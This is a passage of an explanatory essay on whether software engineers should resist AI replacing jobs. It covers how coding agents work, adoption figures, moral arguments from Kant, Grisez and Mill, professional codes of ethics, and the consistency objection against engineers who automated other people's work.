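# Should software engineers resist being replaced by AI?

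## What is being replaced, and what resisting it can mean

Software engineers design, write and maintain computer programs. For most of the profession's history, they typed the code themselves. Since 2025, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have taken over much of that typing, and engineers disagree about how to respond. Some use the tools all day. Others refuse to use them or campaign for limits on them, because they expect the tools to put people out of work. The dispute also extends beyond the profession, because much software does work that other people used to be paid to do, and engineers affect those people's jobs through what they agree to build.

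### How a coding agent works

The dispute centres on the coding agent, a language model that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines it as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary program that connects the model to a computer. The model can only produce text on its own, and the harness turns some of that text into actions.

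Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the mechanism in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, such as one for running commands on the user's machine. The model returns either a final message or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

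Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an everyday use of the company's own agent. An engineer types "fix the failing tests" (tests are small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should). The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them, and runs the tests again. If something still fails, the agent uses the new error message in its next attempt. The engineer can interrupt at any point but never has to name a file or a command.

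Autocomplete handles much smaller pieces of work than an agent does. *Waypoint* (2026) recounts that the first AI coding assistants offered completions and conversation while developers directed and integrated the output. The engineer still chose which file to open, what to write next and how to check it. An agent takes over most of the steps between stating a goal and looking at a result.

Compilers are a harder comparison, because they also took over work that programmers once did by hand. Programmers stopped writing machine instructions and wrote in languages such as Fortran, which a compiler translates into those instructions. English prompts may be the next step, though the software writer Martin Fowler notes one difference in *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*. He could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get "the exact same bugs", whereas the same prompt can produce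 different programs on different days.

Compilers and coding agents also differ in what they decide. Fortran code settles what the program will do, and the compiler works out how the machine should do it. A request in English leaves a lot open, such as what should happen when a customer leaves the postcode blank, so the agent makes some of the small design decisions that compilers always left to the programmer. *Djinnlang* (2026), a proposal to put a language model inside a compiler, would close those gaps by requiring the programmer to write a specification that allows only one meaning. Other software would then check the model's output against it. Under those conditions, programmers would almost never need to read the generated code. Ordinary prompting meets neither condition, so somebody still has to check the result.

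### How far replacement has gone by late 2026

In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers there increasingly "direct and review" the work instead of writing it line by line. From July through September, average daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes, or report what share of the generated code goes into use without human edits.

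According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Claude's share of Anthropic's production code rose from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025 to above 80% by the second quarter of 2026. One employee had not written any code for about five months.

None of this means that Claude does 90% of an engineer's job. Anthropic has a figure for something closer to the job itself. It says Claude leads about a quarter of the work of building its next models, according to a September 2026 news report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The gap between the two figures roughly reflects the difference between leading a project and writing its code. Also, 45 times as much code does not amount to 45 times as much useful software.

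Anthropic is an extreme case, since it builds the tool and is among its heaviest users. Elsewhere, many developers use agents but rely on them less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents in 2025 and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Those developers vary widely in how much they hand over. Some treat the agent as a powerful editor for mechanical changes, while others practise "vibe coding", leaving both the code and its internal design to the agent. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), developers working on production software for businesses usually delegated only small, well-bounded tasks that an agent could finish in a minute or less. They let agents run longer on prototypes, for about 20 minutes.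 Those interviews probably understate how much developers delegate now, because, as Ververs and colleagues warn, research on coding agents lags well behind practice. Ververs and colleagues also cite an August 2026 McKinsey study in which productivity at least doubled at 25% of organisations and fell at 30%.

Ververs and colleagues studied the writings of four prominent early adopters from 2025, all of whom still made decisions about architecture (the overall structure of a system) themselves. In their 2026 survey, agents were doing much more, but people remained accountable for the outcome. People don't always supervise agents closely, though. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents, a sample not meant to be representative. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command,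 without looking closely. Most respondents had a lighter workload than before, but many found supervision mentally demanding.

### Displacement, augmentation and the job nobody advertised

Displacement is losing a job, or the chance to be hired into one, because a machine now does the work. Augmentation is using a tool that lets a worker do more while staying in the job. Anthropic presents the 45-fold rise in code per engineer as augmentation, saying that Claude amplifies what its employees get done. Alenezi (2026) reviews 23 studies in *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* and concludes the same about the whole profession. He argues that engineers move from writing code to directing agents and verifying their output, and that AI "does not replace human engineers".

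That conclusion is about the role, which can survive even as fewer people hold it. Take a team of ten whose members each become twice as productive. If the employer wants twice as much software, all ten stay, and the tool has augmented them. If it wants the same amount as before, five can do the work, and if the employer lets the other five go, the tool has augmented half the team and displaced the rest. The outcome depends on how much more software people want once it gets cheaper and what the employer does with the savings, not on the tool's design.

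Displacement can also happen without dismissals. Workers who are laid off know they have lost a job, and they can complain, sue or strike. When a firm stops replacing people who leave, or cancels its graduate intake, the loss falls on applicants who may never learn that the job would have existed. Looking for displacement in employment statistics therefore means checking hiring as well as dismissals. Even if staff bargain for protection against layoffs and get it, the firm can still shrink by hiring less, at the expense of applicants who had no say in the bargaining.

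### Whose job is at stake

An engineer may worry about a coding agent that threatens their own job, or may work on a product that eliminates someone else's. *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI* (Goedecke, 2026) lists typing pools, travel agencies, data entry and record stores among the businesses that software emptied out. It is one side of an October exchange with the programmer Glyph over whether engineers who automated others' work are entitled to object to AI replacing them.

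The two positions differ in motive and in power. Engineers defending their own jobs have an obvious stake, which motivates them to act but also gives others a reason to discount what they say. They may also have little leverage, since their employer can buy a coding agent from another company. Engineers who object to a product that displaces other people usually gain nothing by objecting, and may lose a promotion or a job. But they work on the product itself, which gives them leverage that the people it displaces lack. Some engineers are in both positions, such as those at AI companies who improve the coding agents that write their own code.

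### Forms of resistance

Resistance here means any deliberate attempt to stop, slow or set conditions on displacement. It takes several forms, which require very different things of the person resisting.

| Form | What an engineer does | What its effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to use the tools | Writes code by hand, or moves to an employer that allows it | Employers who accept the difference in speed |
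| Declining to build them | Turns down a project or a job whose product would displace people | Skills that are hard to find elsewhere |
| Objecting inside a firm | Argues with managers against a project, or for terms such as retraining | Managers with some discretion, and a reason to listen |
| Project rules | Helps write a rule that limits AI-written contributions to a shared codebase | Control over what the project accepts |
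| Union bargaining | Negotiates contract terms on notice, consent or severance | Enough members to make a dispute costly |
| Political action | Campaigns for laws, taxes or support for displaced workers | Allies outside the profession |
| Sabotage | Secretly damages or degrades a system | Avoiding detection; it is usually illegal |

Under this definition, a union that accepts automation in return for a year's severance pay is resisting, even though it doesn't stop the automation. An engineer who avoids coding agents only for love of writing code is not, because they aren't trying to slow displacement. From the outside, this engineer can look the same as one who avoids the agents to slow displacement, so a count of people who decline to use AI would overstate resistance.

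### Four questions inside "reasonable"

Someone who asks whether it is reasonable to resist could be asking whether resistance is morally permitted, whether it is morally required, whether it serves the engineer's own interest, or whether it prevents, delays or softens the displacement.

People often confuse these. *The Death of the Software Craftsman* (2026), an essay by a programmer with thirty years of experience, separates them unusually well. The author accepts a long list of moral complaints about AI tools and still concludes that anyone who abstains from them will eventually have to leave professional programming. The essay's other options are to adopt the tools fully or to sell handwritten code to customers who want a higher standard, though even people who code by hand must use the tools enough to know what they do badly. This advice is about earning a living, and it leaves open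 whether someone who abstains and changes career has done the right thing.

Suppose a retailer employs 40 people to answer customers' messages, and a manager asks an engineer to build a system that will answer most of the messages automatically. The manager expects to keep six people for difficult cases, and the engineer thinks about refusing to build the system.

Refusing to build the system seems permissible on most views, at least if the engineer is open about it and accepts the consequences. It is much less clear whether the engineer is obliged to refuse. That depends on what the company owes the 34 workers, whether they will find other work, and how much weight customers' shorter waits and lower prices should get. The engineer's own interest favours building the system, because refusing puts their career at risk and their job was never in danger. If a colleague can take over the project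 next week, refusing won't save the 34 jobs.

Small changes to the case can affect each answer differently. If this engineer is the only one who understands the retailer's order system, refusing might keep the support team employed for another year, but it would be just as bad for the engineer's prospects. If the engineer agrees to build the system but presses for the team to shrink only as people leave, the personal risk falls and the request has some chance of success. If it succeeds, nobody is dismissed, but there are still 34 fewer jobs, and the people who would have applied for them bear the loss.

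No single kind of evidence can answer all four questions. Moral argument, including professional bodies' codes of conduct, bears on what is permitted and what is required, but it can't establish that a refusal would save anyone's job. Economic theory identifies who gains and who loses when work gets cheaper, and when the gains could cover the losses. This informs the moral questions without settling them, because a gain large enough to compensate the support team doesn't help the team unless someone pays them. Productivity experiments test how much of the work the tools can do, which bears on how real the threat is and on what an engineer gives up by not using them. Employment data can show whether displacement is under way and which workers it affects, though it is hard to separate AI from other causes of a weak job market. Surveys and personal accounts record what engineers believe, what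 they have refused and what they lost by refusing, so they help most with the question of self-interest. The best evidence on whether resistance works comes from cases in which people tried it, both in earlier waves of automation and in the contracts and project rules of the past few years.

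## Moral arguments and professional codes on removing other people's jobs

Most writing on the ethics of automation addresses governments, which could pay displaced workers a basic income, or managers, who choose which tasks to automate. Matthew Marshall, a robotics engineer at Kennesaw State University in the United States, wrote *A Roboticist's Guide to the Engineering Ethics of Job Automation* (2023) for the people who build the machines. He asks whether it is right to develop new job-replacing technology in the present economy, and whether it is right to use existing technology to automate jobs. The retailer's engineer, whose system would shrink a support team from 40 people to six, probably faces the second question, since another company would supply the system's language model.

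### Courage and prudence

Marshall begins with Aristotle, who held that a virtue lies between two failings. Courage lies between cowardice and foolhardiness, and aspiration between having no professional drive and wanting success regardless of the harm to other people. A truthful engineer faces automation's harms as well as its benefits, and a prudent one can foresee how a choice is likely to turn out. Given robots' effect on employment, Marshall concludes that a courageous and aspirational engineer will avoid job-replacing work unless unusual circumstances make that imprudent. He also considers it virtuous to campaign for policies such as a basic income.

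Much of Marshall's argument depends on what robots do to employment. He cites economists at Boston University and MIT who found that industrial robots lowered employment and wages across the United States, especially in the areas that used them. He also cites a World Economic Forum forecast that robots would create 97 million jobs in five years and displace 85 million. That net gain does little to help his case, although the forum added that job creation was slowing. An engineer who expects displaced workers to find decent jobs quickly could be brave, truthful and prudent and still build the support system. Virtue gives engineers a reason to look hard at how their work affects other people, but they also need evidence to know what those effects are.

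An engineer can also show courage without refusing. If the retailer's engineer has a better-paid offer elsewhere, leaving takes very little courage, and staying and telling the manager that the support staff need six months' notice might take more. For an engineer with children and no other offer, prudence may fully excuse building the system. In the support case, then, the virtue argument amounts to a presumption against building the system, which either good prospects for the staff or bad prospects for the engineer could outweigh.

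### Kant's test and the wording of a maxim

Marshall's other argument is meant to be stricter. Immanuel Kant proposed testing an action by stating its maxim, a short description of what one is doing and why, and asking whether one could will that everybody act on it. His example is a person who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone made such promises, no lender would believe them and the trick would stop working, so the maxim fails the test.

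Marshall tests the maxim "I will work to create technology that eliminates jobs." He argues that if everyone followed it, all jobs would eventually disappear, including the roboticist's own, and no one could follow it any longer. He adds that the roboticist needs employment and so could not want this outcome.

The claim that the law cancels itself is weak. If everyone lied, the borrower would never get the money, but if everyone eliminated jobs, the roboticist's purpose would be achieved and there would be nothing more to do. Curing every disease would likewise leave nothing more to cure, and nobody thinks doctors should stop. F. H. Bradley raised this objection to Kant in 1876, using the duty to help the poor as his example.

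The argument that people need employment is better. Someone who lives on wages can't consistently want a world without them. But this argument is about income, so it no longer holds if people can live well without a job. Marshall more or less accepts this. His firmest conclusion is that a roboticist must not develop new job-replacing technology in a society without a basic income or something like it. He bases this on a variant of Kant's test in which a maxim must work as a law of nature. He reasons that species naturally act to further their own expansion, so a practice that impoverishes most members of a species could not be such a law.

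He also concedes that the result depends on the maxim's wording. "I will create technology that increases wealth and income for its owners" describes the same work and passes. He leaves the reader to find the most accurate wording.

One good candidate for the maxim is "I will reduce the labour a task needs." It passes easily, because everyone could act on it and a reasonable person could want to live in the resulting world. Farmers, nurses and accountants would all look for ways to get the same result with less effort, as people have done for centuries.

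On Kant's account, a maxim is the principle a person actually acts on, so they can't pick whichever true description of their action gives the convenient answer. One way to identify the maxim is to ask what the person would count as failure. Suppose the support system works, and the retailer is growing so fast that it moves all 34 people into other jobs. The engineer may well call that a success, in which case the engineer's maxim is about labour. If the manager calls it a failure because the wage bill hasn't fallen, the manager is acting on a different maxim, about removing people from the payroll, even though both worked on the same project.

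The wording about labour omits what happens to the workers. A more complete version would be, "I will reduce the labour a task needs, even when the people who did it will have no other income and nobody will help them." Kant argued that no one can rationally will a world in which people never help each other, since anyone may come to need help. This version therefore fails because it includes the condition that nobody will help. An engineer who builds the system but presses for notice, retraining and severance isn't acting on that principle. So the repaired Kantian argument supports a duty not to abandon the people one displaces, which is much weaker than a duty not to displace them.

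Marshall is more lenient about existing technology. "I will apply existing technology to eliminating jobs" passes his test because the technology of the day could not eliminate every job, so by his reasoning the retailer's engineer may go ahead. But the support staff lose their jobs when somebody installs the system, so it is odd to restrain only the inventor. His argument also permits less as technology improves. He published it in March 2023, about two years before coding agents came into wide use, so it needs regular checking against what machines can now do.

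Kant also held that one must never treat people merely as means, which bears more directly on how the engineer does the work. Suppose the engineer needs examples of good replies and asks the support staff to mark their best ones without saying why. The staff would be helping to end their own jobs with no chance to refuse or to ask for anything in return. On Kant's view, that is wrong even if the dismissals are not, and the engineer can easily avoid it by telling the staff what the examples are for.

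### Displacement as a side effect

The Catholic moral philosopher Germain Grisez also distinguished between aiming at job losses and merely expecting them, in an older and more practical answer. *Is it morally wrong to increase efficiency at the cost of jobs?* (1997), question 113 in his book *Difficult Moral Questions*, replies to an engineer whose job was to compare the costs of different ways to get something done. The engineer's analyses usually favoured machines. The savings on wages repaid the investment within a few years, and after that the cost might fall by half or more. The people who lost their jobs were often telephone operators, data entry clerks and cashiers. The engineer asked how to recognise when replacing workers becomes immoral, and when, if ever, to quit.

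Grisez's answer draws on double effect, a doctrine about actions that have both a good and a bad result. The traditional version permits such an action if it meets four conditions. Grisez does not go through them one by one, but his reasoning addresses most of them.

1. **The act must be good or neutral in itself.** Getting an acceptable result with less work removes drudgery and frees people for leisure or for other work, so there is nothing inherently wrong with looking for ways to do it.
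2. **The person must not intend the bad effect.** Managers do intend to cut their payrolls, but they hardly intend that the people they dismiss should stay unemployed. The engineer need not intend any harm to them either.
3. **The bad effect must not be the means to the good one.** A company saves the same amount whether a former cashier finds a better job next week or spends two years looking. The hardship contributes nothing to the saving.
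4. **There must be a good enough reason to accept the bad effect.** Here Grisez relies on fairness and mercy. He asks whether the people who set the policy can fairly accept the unemployment it may cause, and whether the engineer can fairly take part.

The third condition is the most doubtful. The retailer saves money by no longer employing 34 people, so the job loss is not a side effect, though the hardship may be. Double effect therefore excuses the engineer only if losing a job is harmless in itself and the harm comes later, from being without income. That may be true of someone who is glad to leave, but it is harder to believe of someone who liked the work.

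Most of Grisez's reply concerns fairness. He thinks employers have some responsibility to reassign displaced workers, retrain them or help them find other jobs, but this is limited by their duties to other employees, customers, suppliers and investors. Where workers need more help than businesses and private agencies can give, he says, public authorities have considerable responsibility. He also assigns some responsibility to the workers themselves, for instance if they ran up debts assuming their jobs were safe or neglected to keep learning. He grants that many people who did everything right still get badly hurt.

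Engineers should urge managers or public officials to reduce the harm to workers who lose their jobs, and suggest ways to do it. They understand what is coming earlier than most people and may be able to explain the injustice clearly, or even organise pressure. But the duty has limits, because engineers may reasonably avoid risking their own livelihood, especially if it supports a family.

If nobody listens, Grisez thinks the engineer may carry on, because quitting the field "will do nothing to mitigate the injustice" and the work presumably benefits customers and many employees. Michele Loi, whom Marshall cites, likewise thinks individual roboticists have no duty to hold back, because doing so would change little. Grisez makes one exception. An engineer could be obliged to leave an employer that plans to treat displaced workers with egregious injustice, if the engineer can quit without neglecting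 other responsibilities and quitting might prevent or significantly reduce the injustice. The exception will be rare because all these conditions must hold at once. Grisez also advises engineers to become very good at their jobs, because managers listen to people they can't easily replace.

On this view the retailer's engineer can build the support system but has to say something about the 34 people. If the retailer planned to dismiss them the day before they qualified for a promised payment, and the engineer were the only person who could finish the project, the exception might apply. Grisez also points out that "more efficient" sometimes just means worse, and that if the company keeps the savings, the customers lose as well. This objection would apply to a system that answers messages cheaply by wearing customers down until they stop writing.

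Other writers in the same religious tradition are stricter. The Catholic Health Association's *A Catholic Theology of Employment at Will* treats a cut in the workforce as justified only as a last resort. It also requires justification for eliminating vacant positions, so a retailer that shrank its support team only as people left would still have to defend the reduction. A profitable retailer that only wants lower costs would probably fail this test but pass Grisez's. A problem with the stricter standard is that firms adopt most labour-saving technology to save money rather than to survive, so telephone companies might still be connecting calls by hand if every employer had followed it.

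Mayor's *Ethics and automation* recounts a comparison by Susan Winterberg of the Harvard Kennedy School of how Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, handled two rounds of job cuts. In 2008, after a year of record profit, Nokia closed a plant in Bochum, Germany. Workers arrived to find the gates locked and learned at a nearby arena that their jobs were moving abroad. Nokia lost money and customers to the protests and boycotts that followed. When it restructured its phone business in 2011, it gave months of notice and offered other jobs inside the company, training, or grants for a new career. It also invited competitors to its career fairs. Research projects stayed on course, and employee engagement, which usually drops during a restructuring, held up. Competition and relocation caused these job losses, not automation, and two episodes at one company can't prove that treating workers well benefits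 the employer. They do show that a large firm can provide the help Grisez has in mind. Such help may not be common, since Meera Sampath, a researcher at the State University of New York whom Mayor also quotes, thinks most companies automate mainly to cut costs or improve performance.

### Losing in fair competition

In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that disappointed competitors have no legal or moral right to be spared their loss. He observes that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's loss, but argues that society is better off if this doesn't stop people from pursuing their aims. In his view, society should step in only when the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

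If that covers the support team, then neither the engineer nor the company that sells the language model wrongs anyone. The engineer would have no special duty to speak up, let alone to refuse, and Marshall and Grisez would both be asking too much.

Mill's argument about competition can apply even though a machine doesn't want the job or gain anything from getting it, because the company selling the system does want the retailer's money. For the retailer, buying automated replies is much like hiring an outside call centre, which Mill plainly would not forbid.

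A more serious difference is that a person who fails an examination can usually sit another one, and somebody else gets the place. Competition between applicants for a support job also leaves the number of jobs unchanged, but automating 34 of those jobs leaves fewer for everyone who might have applied. If other retailers automate similar jobs in the same year, the staff can't simply find the same work there. Mill's argument rests on the general interest, so it holds only if the gains from free competition outweigh such losses. In most past cases they probably did. Whether they still do is an economic question that can't be settled in advance by appealing to the freedom to compete.

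Mill also had in mind people competing for a prize, and the retailer isn't competing with its own support staff. It hired them, and it may have made them promises or encouraged them to turn down other work. A rival seller has no such obligations to them. So the passage is a better defence of the company that sells the system than of the employer that buys it. The engineer works for the employer and is in effect helping it decide how to treat colleagues.

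In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill defended machinery as a long-run benefit to workers but wrote that governments must relieve, and if possible prevent, the harm it does to the people living through the change. He thought legislators should slow investment in machinery if it ever went fast enough to cut seriously into the funds for paying labour. Mill's position across the two books is that a displaced worker has no right to the job but is owed help, mostly by the state. This is closer to Grisez's view than the passage on competition suggests, though Mill places less of the burden on employers and engineers.

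Mill's argument also allows the engineer to turn down the support project. If people may pursue their own aims even when others lose by it, the manager has no more right to the engineer's help than the staff have to their jobs. The same limits apply, so the engineer may refuse openly, but accepting the project and secretly making it fail would be treachery.

### What a job provides besides pay

In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), the political philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog argue that work gives people more than income. It also lets them become excellent at something, contribute to society, belong to a community and win recognition from others. People could in principle get these goods elsewhere, but most adults spend so much of their waking life at work that they have a realistic chance of getting them only there. Gheaus and Herzog therefore treat access to these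 goods as a matter of justice. If they are right, severance pay and basic income would not make up for everything people lose with a job.

Somebody in the support team has probably become very good at calming furious customers, and other people know this and ask for their help. That ends on the day they leave, however soon they find another job, and a year's pay doesn't replace it. If Gheaus and Herzog are right, dismissal is itself a harm, and the third condition of double effect is hard to satisfy. The compensation test also becomes harder to apply, since a payment that covers the lost wages may not make up for the other things the person loses.

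John Danaher takes nearly the opposite view in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that paid work is bad for most people and getting worse. Employers have too much power over their workers, pay is unequal and often insecure, work spreads into free time, and many people don't like their jobs. People can find excellence, community and recognition in games, hobbies, families and voluntary projects, and would have more time for those if machines did the work. Danaher thinks we should hasten the end of paid work and arrange society so that people can live well without it.

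The disagreement depends on what displaced people can get outside employment, which for the moment isn't much. Whether customer support is a good job doesn't settle it, because for some people it is, and for others it means reading from a script while a timer runs. The 34 workers would have the same rent to pay and less money, in a society that has not reorganised itself around leisure. Danaher's argument may be a good reason to welcome a future with less paid work, but it doesn't excuse the retailer for dismissing people without help now. Gheaus and Herzog's argument doesn't show that the retailer must keep these particular jobs, since another workplace could provide the same goods of work.

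Their list is more useful for judging how to automate. If the system answers all the easy messages, the six people who stay will deal with angry or desperate customers all day. An engineer could instead design it to draft replies that staff finish, or to leave staff a mix of easy and hard messages. Either design would preserve more of what made the work worth doing, but would save the retailer less money.

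### What the professional codes ask

Moral philosophers disagree, but engineers also have written standards from their professional societies. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) has a code for everyone who works in computing, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2020) has one for its members in all branches of engineering. A joint task force of the two societies wrote a third for software engineers, the *Code of Ethics* (IEEE Computer Society, copyright 1999).

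| Clause | What it asks | Bearing on the support project |
|---|---|---|
| ACM 1.1 | Give priority to less advantaged people when interests conflict | Favours the staff over shareholders, less clearly over customers |
| ACM 1.2 | Avoid harm, and undo or reduce any unintended harm | Supports notice, retraining and severance, if dismissal counts as harm |
| ACM 2.1 | Respect the dignity of people the work affects, and communicate openly | Rules out hiding the system's purpose from staff |
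| ACM 2.6 | Let ethical judgment decide whether to take an assignment | Permits refusal |
| ACM 3.3 | As a leader, improve the quality of working life | Helps the six who stay more clearly than the 34 who go |
| IEEE Computer Society 1.03 | Approve only software that does not diminish quality of life | Could block the project on a strict reading |
| IEEE Computer Society 2.07 | Report significant issues of social concern to the employer | Obliges the engineer to raise the job losses |
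| IEEE Computer Society 2.09 | Promote no interest adverse to the employer unless a higher ethical concern is at stake, then disclose it | Allows open objection, not secret delay |
| IEEE, on treating others fairly | Avoid injuring anyone's employment by false or malicious actions | Does not cover an open, honest project |

Neither the ACM code nor the joint code has a clause on job loss. The closest passage in the ACM booklet is in the introductory letter, where the president acknowledges that computing can affect people's "lives and livelihoods" in unintended ways. The IEEE code mentions employment in a clause on rumours and verbal or physical abuse, which is aimed at conduct such as spreading lies to get a colleague fired. IEEE SA's *Participant Behavior* (2026), a set of rules for people who work on the organisation's technical standards, still includes that clause among its core principles.

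The argument therefore depends mostly on the general clauses about harm and the public good. The ACM code defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". Losing one's income is certainly a negative consequence, and the code's list of examples, which includes injury and damage to property, is explicitly incomplete. But the code contains no test for whether that loss is unjust, so an engineer who holds Mill's view of competition and one who shares Marshall's could both find support in the clause.

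The clause is firmer about what the people responsible must do. They must undo unintended harm or reduce it "as much as possible", make sure that any harm intentionally built into a system is ethically justified, and minimise the harm in both cases. This resembles double effect, but it goes further than Grisez, who lets an employer stop helping once the burden becomes unreasonable. If dismissal counts as harm, the retailer's engineer has to do something for the staff whether or not anyone intended to hurt them.

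Under clause 3.6 of the same code, people who retire an old computer system should warn its users long before support ends and help them move to an alternative. The code has no matching rule for people whose jobs a system replaces, although the support staff would also need advance notice and help moving to other work.

The IEEE Computer Society code comes closer to their situation in its preamble, where engineers are to "analyze how the least empowered will be affected by their decisions". Clause 3.03 also requires them to identify and address the economic issues a project raises. Together with the reporting duty in clause 2.07, this makes silence hard to defend. The retailer's engineer may be obliged to raise the 34 jobs with the manager even if they think the project is justified.

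The code gives less support to engineers whose own jobs are at risk. Clause 6.05 bars them from promoting their own interest at the expense of the profession, client or employer. Read literally, that would forbid asking for a raise, so it can't be meant that strictly. But an employer could cite it against staff who demand limits on coding agents, along with clause 8.02, on learning to produce good software at reasonable cost and in reasonable time. Engineers would have a stronger case if they could show that the limits also served the public, for example by keeping enough people who understand the codebase.

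### The force of a code without a licence

Donald Gotterbarn led the drafting of both the ACM code and the joint code. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), he suggests that programmers ask themselves, "Should I facilitate things that are bad for society?" In his view, the ACM code emphatically rules this out. That principle is easy to accept but gives the retailer's engineer little guidance, because people disagree about whether a smaller support team and cheaper service are bad for society.

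Xconomy also reports that ACM wants to put computing on a par with professions such as medicine and law, which have their own codes. Doctors and lawyers can lose the licence they need to practise, but most software engineers don't need one. In the United States, the council that sets engineering licence examinations dropped its software examination in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. Breaking the ACM code is "inconsistent with membership", and the association can take remedial action against a member. It can't discipline engineers who never joined, and a member it expelled could still work as an engineer.

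A code might still influence people who face no penalty. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave short ethical scenarios to 63 students and 105 professional developers and told some of them to consider the ACM code while deciding. The instruction had no observable effect on the decisions. Years of training in professional ethics might do more than reading a code before a survey. Still, the result gives little reason to think the code alone would change what the retailer's engineer does.

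All three codes also predate language models that can do a support team's work. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has a code for AI professionals, but adapted it from ACM's. By contrast, the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE, 2026) overhauled its conduct rules in April, partly because of AI. A code could address displacement without forbidding it, by requiring engineers to estimate how many jobs a system will remove and tell the people concerned before work begins.

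For now, the codes are most useful to an engineer who has already decided to object. An objection that cites a published duty to report social concerns sounds less like a personal complaint, and clause 5.12 of the IEEE Computer Society code bars managers from punishing anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project. That protection depends on the manager accepting the code. If the retailer has never adopted it and fires the engineer for objecting, any remedy must come from employment law or the engineer's contract.

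## Whether engineers who automated others' work may object

The professional codes give engineers some backing when they speak up about job losses. But some engineers raise the consistency objection against their own profession, arguing that people who made a living by automating others' work have forfeited the right to complain when someone automates theirs.

### The argument from Goedecke and Ptacek

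In the October 2026 essay that set off much of the recent argument, Goedecke argues that a commercial program is valuable because it takes over a task the customer would otherwise pay a person to do. (A footnote exempts games and social networks.) He concludes that engineers have always earned their salaries by putting people out of work. They easily forget this because the job feels like solving puzzles, but he thinks that describes only their experience of the work.

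Many engineers worried about AI now admire the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Goedecke thinks engineers have more in common with the mechanics who built the power looms, and who lost their own dispute over new machinery in 1852. Engineers helped destroy or transform several kinds of job and benefited from it. He calls it "undignified" for them to turn against technological progress just as it reaches their own jobs. If they believe the earlier destruction was wrong, he thinks it is "only fair" that they also destroy or transform their own jobs.

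Goedecke's argument doesn't require automation to be good. He leans towards thinking the industrial revolution was a net benefit, but says he doesn't know whether optimists or pessimists about technology are right. He claims only that engineers have always worked for the optimists' side, whatever they believed.

Readers answered him mostly in comments, many on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and several accepted the charge. He added some concessions to the essay. He accepted that some software does work no human could have done, and that people can oppose AI for reasons unrelated to automation. He also wrote that anyone who hasn't personally profited from automation is "blameless", though he counts engineering managers among those who have profited.

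The concession about software that does what no human could covers more software than it seems to. Nobody employed clerks to search billions of documents in half a second, or to adjust a car's fuel injection many times a second. An engineer who has spent twenty years on engine controllers may have displaced hardly anyone. Even a database that replaced filing clerks answers questions that no firm would have paid clerks to look up. The premise about commercial software is therefore true of much of it and false of a good deal more. How far the objection applies to an engineer depends on what that engineer built, so it is hard to make against the whole profession.

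Ptacek (2025), in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, had made a shorter version of the argument on the blog of Fly.io, a cloud-hosting company. He called software "a field premised on automating other people's jobs away" and asked when his readers had last talked to a travel agent or a record store clerk. He added that programmers do this to each other too, since companies used to pay for databases that they can now get free. Ptacek thought language models might displace many developers and that things could get a lot worse, but he denied that developers had a "high horse" from which to object.

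*The loom-maker's luddism* makes the charge most forcefully, though its author has more reason than most to be angry about AI. The author trained for years as a programmer, couldn't find a software job, and packs meat at a grocery store. The essay lists decades of tools that let fewer or less skilled programmers do the same work, including high-level languages, frameworks and reusable interface components. With few exceptions, programmers welcomed them. The author finds it perfectly understandable that programmers resist AI out of self-interest, but objects when they present that interest as a moral crusade.

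### Whether the complaint is false

The consistency objection might mean that engineers' complaint about displacement is false, that they have no standing to make it, or that fairness obliges them to accept what they did to others. Writers tend to conflate these arguments, which are not equally good.

An engineer's past can't make the complaint false. If it is wrong for the retailer to dismiss 34 support staff without help, it is still wrong when the person pointing this out once wrote payroll software. Goedecke and Ptacek both leave open whether automation does more harm than good, so neither needs to claim that an engineer's past makes the complaint false. The loom-maker essay does argue that automation makes society better off, but its evidence is the falling cost of cloth, which would be just as relevant if a nurse had made the complaint.

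The engineer's stake matters when listeners have to take the engineer's word for something, such as a warning that the company can't safely run its systems with half the staff, but much less when they can check the claim.

### Standing to blame

In *Casting the First Stone*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2006) discussed who has standing to condemn others, in a much harsher setting than workplace automation. He began with a radio interview in which Israel's ambassador to the United Kingdom said that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen separated whether such a condemnation is true from whether this speaker is in a position to make it. People who face an accusation can deny the act, try to justify it, or challenge the accuser's right to condemn them. That last response leaves open whether the act was wrong. Cohen described two grounds for it, that the accuser has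 done something similar and that the accuser shares responsibility for the act in question.

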